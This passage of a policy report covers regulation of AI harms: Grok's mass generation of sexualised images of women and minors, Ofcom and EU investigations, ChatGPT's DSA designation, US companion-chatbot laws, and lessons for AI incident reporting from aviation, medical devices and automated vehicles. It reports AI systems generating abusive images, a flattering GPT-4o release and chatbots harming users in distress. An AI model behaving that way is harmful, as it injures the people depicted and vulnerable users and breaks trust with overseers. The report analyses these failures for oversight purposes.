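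The sample is large enough to support the estimate of 3 million. The estimate of 23,000 rests on only 101 images, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. A bigger issue is that the centre's definition includes swimwear and covers images regardless of whether the person was real or had consented, so not all of the 3 million images are illegal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, because the estimate could be too high or too low and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

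Musk also sued the centre in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. But others found much the same thing. Conger and her colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a separate set of more than 20,000 images, of which 53% showed people in minimal clothing. The definitions differ, but by any of them a very large share of Grok's posts was sexual.

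X restricted the feature in two steps. On 8 January it limited image creation on X to users who pay for certain features, which greatly reduced the number of images. The next week it said nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok mostly did not act on requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make such images in private. X was also slow to remove existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still on the site, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

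Later tests suggest that the problem persisted. In June, *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) described research in which users could still get fake nudes from Grok despite xAI's assurances. The same week, International Business Times UK published *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026). These tests show that the safeguards could fail but not how often, and Grok may well produce far fewer such images than it did in January.

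### What went wrong inside xAI

Grok's text incidents of 2025 involved an unapproved edit and a bad update, while the images came from a feature that worked roughly as built. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the *Washington Post* and cited by Vergnolle. By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. At the January peak, it was posting about 490,000 images a day. To check 1% of them, three people would each have had to judge one image every 18 seconds for eight hours. X also has its own moderators, so this count leaves out some of the available staff, but a team that small would have had to rely on automatic filters.

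The *Post* also reported that safety staff had warned managers that the company's image tools could produce illegal sexual material. If so, the company lacked a safeguard and its managers also overruled a warning. xAI has not published a post-mortem that would confirm or refute this, and it did not respond when Conger and her colleagues asked for comment.

The company had a commercial reason to be slow. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that the past four days had brought the highest engagement in X's history. He did not mention the images, and other news may have contributed to the increase. Still, xAI gained from the extra traffic while the people in the photographs bore most of the harm. This is the gap in Shavell's model of care between the harm a company causes and the share it bears itself, and a regulator's fine is one way to close it.

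### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, moved quickly at first. It contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). When X announced tighter restrictions, Ofcom welcomed them but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026).

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a social network must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on its service, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and remove such content quickly once it knows about it. Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Social networks have further duties to protect children from material that is legal for adults, especially pornography. Ofcom initially investigated X under both sets of duties.

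Ofcom also ran its own tests. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom's researchers planned to use accounts and devices it controlled in February and March. With this approach, the regulator does not depend on the company for evidence about how its product behaves. However, Ofcom announced the audit beforehand, so X knew it would be tested, even if it could not tell which accounts the testers were using.

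In a 14 October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom set aside X's duties to children, without making any finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom had found that pornography behind X's age gate was sometimes visible to accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults. The fault appeared only under specific conditions and was not directly related to Grok, and X had fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it.

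Dropping half the case may help Ofcom finish the more important half. But X will probably pay nothing for the age-gate fault, even though it checked too little and fixed the fault only after a regulator found it. The fix did protect children sooner than a contested fine would have.

Nine months after opening its case on X, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the document that sets out a suspected breach and the evidence for it. X can reply to such a notice before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it.

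Ofcom could act against X under the Online Safety Act because Grok's images appeared on a social network. The Act is harder to apply to standalone chatbots. The law firm Katten explains that it does not apply to a chatbot if users can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore be subject to the Act while a companion app that only talks may not be, even though the companion app is probably riskier for a lonely teenager. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would cover a chatbot that helps someone to kill themselves, but not one that flatters users or makes them dependent on it, because neither is illegal.

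### How the Digital Services Act works

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is more ambitious, because it obliges the largest services to study lawful harms as well as illegal content. It works in stages:

1. Online platforms and search engines publish their average number of monthly users in the EU every six months. Once a service reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission can designate it as a "very large" platform or search engine. The strictest duties start four months later.
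2. The company assesses the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, to users' physical and mental well-being, to fundamental rights, to elections and to public security. It must also make an assessment before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
3. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. It might redesign a feature, for instance, or add age checks.
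4. An independent auditor examines its compliance every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and later publishes the audit report and the risk assessment, with confidential material removed.
5. Researchers approved by a regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask for data that is already publicly accessible.
6. The Commission can demand documents and inspect the company's premises. If it suspects a breach, it sends preliminary findings, and the company can read the file and reply. A final decision against the company can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, that is $1.8 billion.

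The DSA also legally requires a compliance department that is independent of the company's operational staff and reports directly to its top management. This department is much like the second of the three lines of defence.

X has been a very large platform since 2023, so it should have assessed Grok's risks before the images appeared. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a potential risk. She argues that this was a breach because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's own service or a "related system", which the law also covers. One report calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X's controls were managing it.

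This is the main weakness of a system built on self-assessment. The company decides what its report covers, and an auditor who starts from that report may never examine what it leaves out. A company could overlook a new product by honest mistake, but that is harder to believe of a chatbot that posts on X itself and that X's owner constantly advertises.

The Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on X on 26 January 2026. It had already ordered X to preserve its internal documents about the chatbot. The case was still undecided on 3 December. Vergnolle wants the Commission to state clearly which connected services a platform has to assess. She also considers this an easy case by the DSA's standards, since nobody seriously defends sexual images of children. If the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences here, she doubts that it will in cases about disinformation or addictive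 design.

Outside researchers could have helped to find the problem earlier. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, from researching AI-made sexual images on the site. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including denying researchers access to data. That was a separate case, which the Commission had opened two years earlier.

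### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to be designated under the Digital Services Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search features alone in the six months to 30 September, more than four times the threshold for designation.

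OpenAI must meet the additional duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, or by the end of December, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). So in early December OpenAI did not yet have to give the Commission a risk assessment. It already had the general duties of an ordinary search engine, such as publishing transparency reports. The Commission will supervise compliance with the new duties alongside Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, because OpenAI's European business is based in Ireland.

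The search-engine label looks odd for a chatbot, but the platform label had a drawback. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the law on platforms is built on "safe harbour", a protection for hosts similar to Section 230. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are somebody else's content. OpenAI might have welcomed that as a defence when people sued over what ChatGPT wrote.

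The choice leaves it unclear whether the DSA covers ordinary conversation. In Stan's example of a local election, a request for a list of the candidates should fall under the DSA, but a discussion of whom to vote for may not. Most of the harms that have led to lawsuits arose in discussions of the second kind, without a web search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine are more hopeful in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Vergnolle's argument about Grok partly depends on the same term. If the Commission reads it broadly in X's case, OpenAI will find it hard to leave conversations out of its report. But a narrower reading is possible, since Vermeulen and Lemoine also mention that the Commission designated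 Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

If the DSA covers conversations, OpenAI will have to assess each year whether ChatGPT harms users' mental well-being. Flattery and emotional dependence would be obvious things to examine. An approved researcher could ask how many users show signs of suicidal planning under each version of the model, which only OpenAI can measure now. If the DSA covers only search, the same researcher could study which websites ChatGPT cites but not how it talks to someone in distress.

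Even a broad reading of the rules would do little to catch the small changes where internal oversight is weakest. The flattering version of GPT-4o was live for only a few days in April 2025, and an annual assessment could easily miss it. The duty to assess risks before a launch applies to new functions with a critical impact, and a company could argue that one added line in a system prompt isn't a function. The Commission has not had to decide this for a chatbot.

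Other duties also fit ChatGPT awkwardly. A very large service that recommends content must offer an option that does not rely on profiling the user, such as a plain list of popular clips on a video site. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules*, suggests that ChatGPT could comply by letting users switch off its memory of earlier chats. But people reveal their health, politics and mood within a single conversation, and the next answer draws on what they have said, as it must to be useful.

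Advertising is more promising. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August, a week before the designation. It matches them to the topic of the conversation, and advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations where their products may be relevant. The DSA requires a public archive of advertisements that includes the main criteria used to target particular groups. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish the hints for each advertisement, which would show whether a company can ask for its advertisements to appear when a user describes symptoms of an illness. OpenAI may reply that the rule doesn't apply because a topic is not a group of people.

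### Laws written for chatbots

American states have passed narrower laws aimed at chatbots that people treat as companions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can plausibly fall within the definition, since many people use it for company.

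The operator must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. It must publish the details of this protocol. For users it knows to be minors, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

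SB 243 uses the word "knows" but does not require age checks, so a company that never asks a user's age can more easily say it did not know. Legislators removed a requirement for regular third-party audits before the bill passed.

From July 2027, operators must send a yearly report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports. This regular, mandatory public count will be an improvement on OpenAI's occasional voluntary disclosures.

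Like other incident counts, a count of crisis referrals could make the more careful company look worse. If two companies each have 1,000 users in crisis, one that notices and refers 900 of them will report three times as many referrals as one that notices and refers 300. A company could also raise its count by showing a helpline to everyone who mentions a bad day. Reports of these referrals would be more useful if they included the share of real crises that the company's detector misses, and the number of users who showed signs of crisis before and after each major update.

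New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, is similar but simpler. It requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular notices that the companion is not human. Legislators in both states considered further chatbot bills in 2026, SB 1119 in California and S9051B in New York.

The table compares the two state laws already in force by January 2026 with the European ones.

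| Law | Age checks | Self-harm | Risk assessment | Independent audit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT | A possible measure against risks to minors | Part of the assessment of well-being | Yearly, and before critical new functions | Yearly; the company picks the auditor | European Commission, with the Irish regulator |
| UK Online Safety Act, where it covers a chatbot | "Highly effective" checks for pornography | Duties on illegal encouragement of suicide, and on content harmful to children | Required | No yearly audit; Ofcom can run its own tests | Ofcom |
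| California SB 243 | None; extra duties for known minors | Published protocol and yearly report | None | None | People injured by a violation, who can sue |
| New York's 2025 companion law | None | Protocol with referral to crisis services | None | None | State attorney general |

California's SB 243 is unusual in letting an injured person sue for a court order and at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. This makes small claims worth bringing, which ordinary negligence law does not. The statute also requires a crisis protocol, so a claimant no longer has to persuade a court that a careful company would have had one. But users can't easily tell whether a company follows its protocol in other people's conversations, so private lawsuits are a poor substitute for inspections.

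The state laws are more specific than the DSA, which makes them easier to enforce. It is easier to check whether a chatbot displays a reminder every three hours than whether OpenAI has taken "effective" measures against harm to mental well-being. But a company can comply with the reminder rule without helping anyone, because a lonely teenager can dismiss the reminder and keep chatting.

### A ban on "nudification"

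An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026 as part of the AI Act. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed it, because X already had duties under the DSA. She suspects that vigorous enforcement would achieve more than another provision.

The ban does fill a gap, however. The DSA's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply only to services with at least 45 million users in the EU, which a small app built to undress people will never have. A ban is also simpler to apply than a duty to manage risk, because the regulator needn't show that the company's assessment was inadequate. It is hardest to apply to an image generator that can undress people but has many other uses. The dispute will then be about whether the safeguards were good enough, which is roughly what the Grok case is already about.

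### Speech, privacy and delay

Free-speech advocates worry that regulators will push companies into suppressing lawful answers. A company that can be fined for harmful output but not for unnecessary refusals will tend to refuse. Teenagers might then get no answer to questions about sex or self-harm, and adults might get evasive answers about politics. In the United States, the First Amendment could limit what states can require, particularly in laws about what a chatbot may discuss.

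This objection is weak against rules on images like Grok's but much stronger against a vague duty to protect "civic discourse". Under the DSA, companies must also assess risks to freedom of expression, as one of the fundamental rights, so excessive refusals belong in the same report as excessive harm. This is sensible in principle, but nobody yet knows whether the Commission would fine a chatbot company for being too cautious. Duties to test, keep records and disclose results are safer for speech than duties to block particular subjects, and the public would also learn more from them about internal oversight.

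Age checks also burden adults, because a company has to check them to identify children. If software that estimates age from a face or writing style mistook 2% of adults for children, two million out of 100 million adults would have to show an identity document or accept a restricted service. Collecting these documents also creates a risk that they will leak. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to handle disputes about age. A leak would be worse for a chatbot's users if an attacker could link the documents to their conversations.

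To protect privacy, a separate service can confirm that someone is over 18 without telling the chatbot company who they are. A company can also limit strict checks to sexual content and companion characters and leave homework help open to everyone. Some protections, such as a good answer to a suicidal user, should not depend on age. The case for universal identity checks is therefore weaker than the case for making chatbots safer by default, though sexual content is difficult to handle without some check.

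The complaint with the most evidence behind it is that enforcement is slow. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. If the Grok case took as long, preliminary findings would arrive in the second half of 2028. It could move faster, since the Commission's earlier case against X reached that stage in about seven months, but the fine in that case took another year and a half. AI companies replace their models far more often than that. Vergnolle notes that regulators also face political pressure from the American government, which wants Europe to enforce the DSA less.

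The Meta case also suggests that yearly self-assessment can become a routine that doesn't lead a company to fix the problems it identifies. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta identified the risk of scams, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding.

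A slow case can still be worth bringing. The duties apply to the service, so a company remains answerable for a missing risk assessment after it replaces the model, and a decision on what X should have assessed would guide other companies. Regulators can also get results well before a final decision. X first restricted Grok's images three days after Ofcom contacted it, although the public and several other governments were pressing it too. Indonesia and Malaysia went further and temporarily blocked Grok that weekend. Blocking works fast, but it also cuts off people who use the chatbot harmlessly, and a government with less respect for free speech could use the same power against answers it dislikes.

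## What incident databases and other industries' reporting systems show

A court or regulator usually examines one company's failures at a time. Researchers need a collection of cases to find out whether failures are becoming more common or whether several companies are making the same mistake. The three best-known public collections for AI rely heavily on press reports. Other industries have official reporting systems, some decades old, and their record shows what such systems can achieve and where they tend to fail.

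### Three public records of AI incidents

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article. A human editor checks that it describes a specific event and that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. Later articles or lawsuits about the same event go into the existing record. The editors do not decide whether an allegation is true.

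A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee who stops a victim from sending money to a voice-cloning fraudster. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually does not count.

The OECD's monitor lists both incidents, which must involve actual harm, and "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. The process is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. A small model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest. The labels given to individual articles can then overturn the event's label. An article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate entry, so the monitor probably counts some long-running stories more than once.

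The models behind the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* apply the label "hazard" broadly. In November 2026 the monitor listed both a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. Neither entry would help anyone learn how AI products fail.

The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Its definition, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers a sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm, so it excludes any failure that a company keeps quiet.

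| Record | What it includes | Who selects entries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms | Human editors | Incident numbers up to at least 1,828 by mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Actual harms and plausible future harms | Language models | About 18,935 in mid-November 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public events that cause or could cause harm | People who filter public submissions | 1,478 entries in a research dataset from 2026 |

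The AIAAIC figure comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which studied how organisations respond to incidents. The OECD's total is about ten times either of the others, mostly because the OECD collects incidents much more broadly.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Incident counts appear to be rising. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. The database added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, or about 34 a month, according to Atherton (2025) in *AI Incident Roundup*. Judging by the latest number on its front page, it added at least 210 between the start of August and mid-November 2026, or about 60 a month. The OECD's monitor grew by about 23 entries a day between mid-September and mid-November 2026, but the OECD notes that incidents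 have fallen as a share of all AI news.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three factors that a raw incident count combines: how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how likely each harm is to be recorded. The count is roughly the product of the three. Suppose use doubles, harm per use falls by 20%, and journalists become 25% more likely to report each case. The count then doubles (2 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 2), although the product has become safer to use. Total harm still rises by 60% because people use the product more. A regulator would want to know both harm per use and total harm, but can't work out either from the count.

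The editors' choices also affect which incidents the database contains. Between May and July 2026, it added 148 incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that many came from Kosovo because reports of manipulated election videos had prompted him to search the local press and work backwards. At least eight of the 11 added chatbot cases involving self-harm, violence or similar dangers dated from 2024 or 2025. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

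Readers do so anyway. In early 2026 the database's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Four days later a *Guardian* headline called the post a study, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Sean McGregor, who founded the database, co-wrote the paper.

The same paper tests how well a press-based record tracks an official one. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The monthly correlation was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not raise it much. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported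 as many as 22 collisions. In more than half of the months it recorded none, although California received at least one report every month.

The comparison is a little unfair to the database, which also covers places outside California and is not meant to record every minor collision. But a policymaker relying only on press reports would have missed several turning points in the official record, including a shift in early 2020 that probably reflects the pandemic. From late 2020 to late 2024, the database's monthly counts were flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. That decline was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer, but nobody could have looked for it without mileage data.

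The press tends to cover deaths, famous companies and strange behaviour. It mostly misses small losses, harms that the victim never connects with AI, and anything a company settles quietly. News can also be slow. Autonomous vehicle incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the record, though the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. The AI Incident Database accurately describes its contents as representative of "public incidents".

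Companies could fill many of the gaps but rarely do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that he expected companies and governments to contribute their own cases, but after eight years they have not done so as hoped. He attributes this largely to liability. Many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and "flaws", which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

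### What one company's internal records show

Microsoft has let researchers examine its internal records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services that included Azure OpenAI, which gives businesses access to GPT models. It compared these with incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

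| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported first | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among automatic alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to contain an incident (relative units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Chen and colleagues give two main reasons why people spotted so many of the AI incidents first. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for ordinary software. Such tools can detect when a server stops responding but are much worse at detecting when it responds promptly with nonsense, which users often had to report.

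Most of these incidents were not harms as the public databases define them. About half of the severe cases the researchers studied closely involved slow or failing services, and another third involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. The data come from one company and stop in early 2024, and monitoring may well have improved since. Still, a company that makes complaints hard to file would lose one of its best sources of warning.

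Complaints to companies also rarely reach the authorities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had problems with products told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe reporting systems in terms of seven design choices. The table shows these choices for three systems: the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the medical-device reports sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The NHTSA order is not among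 their nine cases.

| Choice | Aviation (ASRS) | Medical devices (FDA) | Automated vehicles (NHTSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Some of both | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots, controllers and other staff, to NASA | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals, to the FDA; doctors and patients may also report | Manufacturers and operators, to NHTSA |
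| Type: safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazards and near misses | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Crashes |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for companies and hospitals | Mandatory |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, which then removes it | The FDA; the public sees the manufacturer's name | NHTSA and the public |
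| What follows a report | Warnings and anonymised publication | Publication, investigation, possible recall | Publication, investigation, possible recall |

Whether an incident reporting system is meant for learning or accountability affects most other decisions about its design. People must feel safe reporting their own mistakes if others are to learn from them, but a regulator needs names and the power to punish to hold anyone accountable. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare, because the threat of a fine discourages the candid reports that learning depends on. An industry that wants both may need two systems.

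Mandatory reporting can reduce harm even if nobody learns much from the reports. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 analysis by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. These laws cut complaints of identity theft by about 10%, perhaps because companies took more care once they knew they would have to report breaches. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by a further 13% or so.

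### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

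The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over running it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all report anything they consider unsafe. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

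Experienced pilots and controllers read the reports, remove names and warn whoever can fix an urgent hazard. ASRS has received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim, or about 40,000 a year. The resulting changes are often small. For instance, ASRS researchers found that crews were especially likely to confuse 10,000 and 11,000 feet. American controllers may now add "eleven thousand" after "one one thousand".

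ASRS cannot show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people don't report. In the early 2000s NASA telephoned about 24,000 pilots to try to find out. Their answers implied at least twice as many bird strikes and near collisions in the air as official records showed, though a later review found serious flaws in the survey. Reporting can be much more complete for a narrow, well-defined event. Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer's estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. At least ten sources contributed to that record, so its completeness did not depend on one group's willingness to report.

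The model does not work everywhere. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

### Medical devices and the missing staplers

A medical device manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year and publishes most of them. Manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports in the agency's central database, according to an estimate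 that Wei and Heim cite.

A report is not an admission that the device was at fault, and federal law generally keeps a hospital's report out of civil lawsuits. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports.

In 1986 Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals. In 1990 Congress made reporting mandatory for hospitals. The 1986 finding is too old to use as an estimate of underreporting today, but it shows how little a regulator may learn when reporting is voluntary.

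Even when reporting is compulsory, the public can remain uninformed. For years the FDA let some manufacturers file summaries outside its public database. In 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while manufacturers filed nearly 10,000 malfunction reports out of public view. Kaiser Health News revealed this in March 2019. The FDA then disclosed that since 2011 it had received more than 41,000 reports about surgical staplers and staples used inside the body, including 366 reports of deaths. It ended the summary programme, released the old data, and in 2021 moved these staplers into a higher-risk class that needs FDA review before sale. The FDA had most of the evidence years before it acted, and a journalist had to uncover it, so press coverage is still useful where an official reporting system exists.

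### Crashes of automated vehicles

NHTSA's order of June 2021 covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that steer and control speed under a human's supervision. Companies must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and the outcome was serious enough, for example if an airbag inflated or someone went to hospital. At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. They also had to report minor crashes involving driverless cars every month. They can ask NHTSA to keep some business information confidential, but they get no immunity.

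The order's reporting trigger does not depend on whether the software caused the crash, so a company cannot withhold a report by blaming the other driver. By May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes with driver assistance and 130 with driverless systems. It is hard to tell from these figures which is safer, because the order does not collect mileage and many more cars have driver assistance.

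Incident reports also depend on what each company can detect. NHTSA found in 2024 that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, but airbags inflate in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police.

Companies can also leave the most serious facts out of their reports. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how the software behaves after a collision, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. The operators of a voluntary database could have corrected the entry, but they would have had no power to fine the company.

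In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They no longer had to report a crash involving driver assistance only because a vehicle needed towing, or a driverless car's minor crash with damage under $1,000. This spared companies paperwork on trivial events, but a fall in reports after that date may reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

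### What carries over to chatbots

The most useful lesson, and the easiest to apply, is to collect a measure of use along with the incidents. For a chatbot, this could be the number of users or conversations on each version of the model. Companies already have these figures, so they would be much easier to obtain than reliable counts of harm.

The practice of reporting near misses should also carry over to AI. A near miss might be a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking a medicine and a relative stepped in. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If chatbots are at all similar, a company that studies only deaths will ignore most of the available evidence. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting near misses in AI.

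Immunity is harder to transfer to AI. The FAA's immunity is valuable to pilots because the agency could otherwise suspend their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and their employers mainly fear lawsuits, which a regulator's promise would not stop. AI companies also compete more directly than airlines do over the information that a good report would contain. Their position may be closer to the railroads' than to the airlines'.

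A crash or a jammed stapler happens at a particular time, but much of the psychological harm from chatbots does not. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely on average, but no single participant had an incident to report. The AI Incident Database's editors need to identify what happened and to whom, so the database will usually not include this kind of harm even if it affects millions of people.

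Privacy also makes chatbot failures hard to detect. When a plane strays from its altitude, two pilots and a controller are watching, and a car crash leaves wreckage, but often only the user sees a chatbot's bad answer. Families tend to find the conversation after the user's death, when they gain access to the phone. The company could search for such cases itself, but it would have to read more of what people tell the chatbot in confidence.

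Disputes over causation need not prevent incident reporting. The FDA accepts reports of suspected harm without a finding of fault, and NHTSA's trigger doesn't depend on cause. But a trigger that ignores cause would work badly for chatbots if it were too broad. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died at that rate, there would be about 81,000 deaths a year among them even if the chatbot had no effect. A duty to report every one would make the few informative cases hard to find. A narrower trigger could depend on both the outcome and the conversation, such as a death soon after the user had discussed suicide with the chatbot. The company would still have to learn of the death, which it usually can't do unless a relative, a doctor or the police get in touch.

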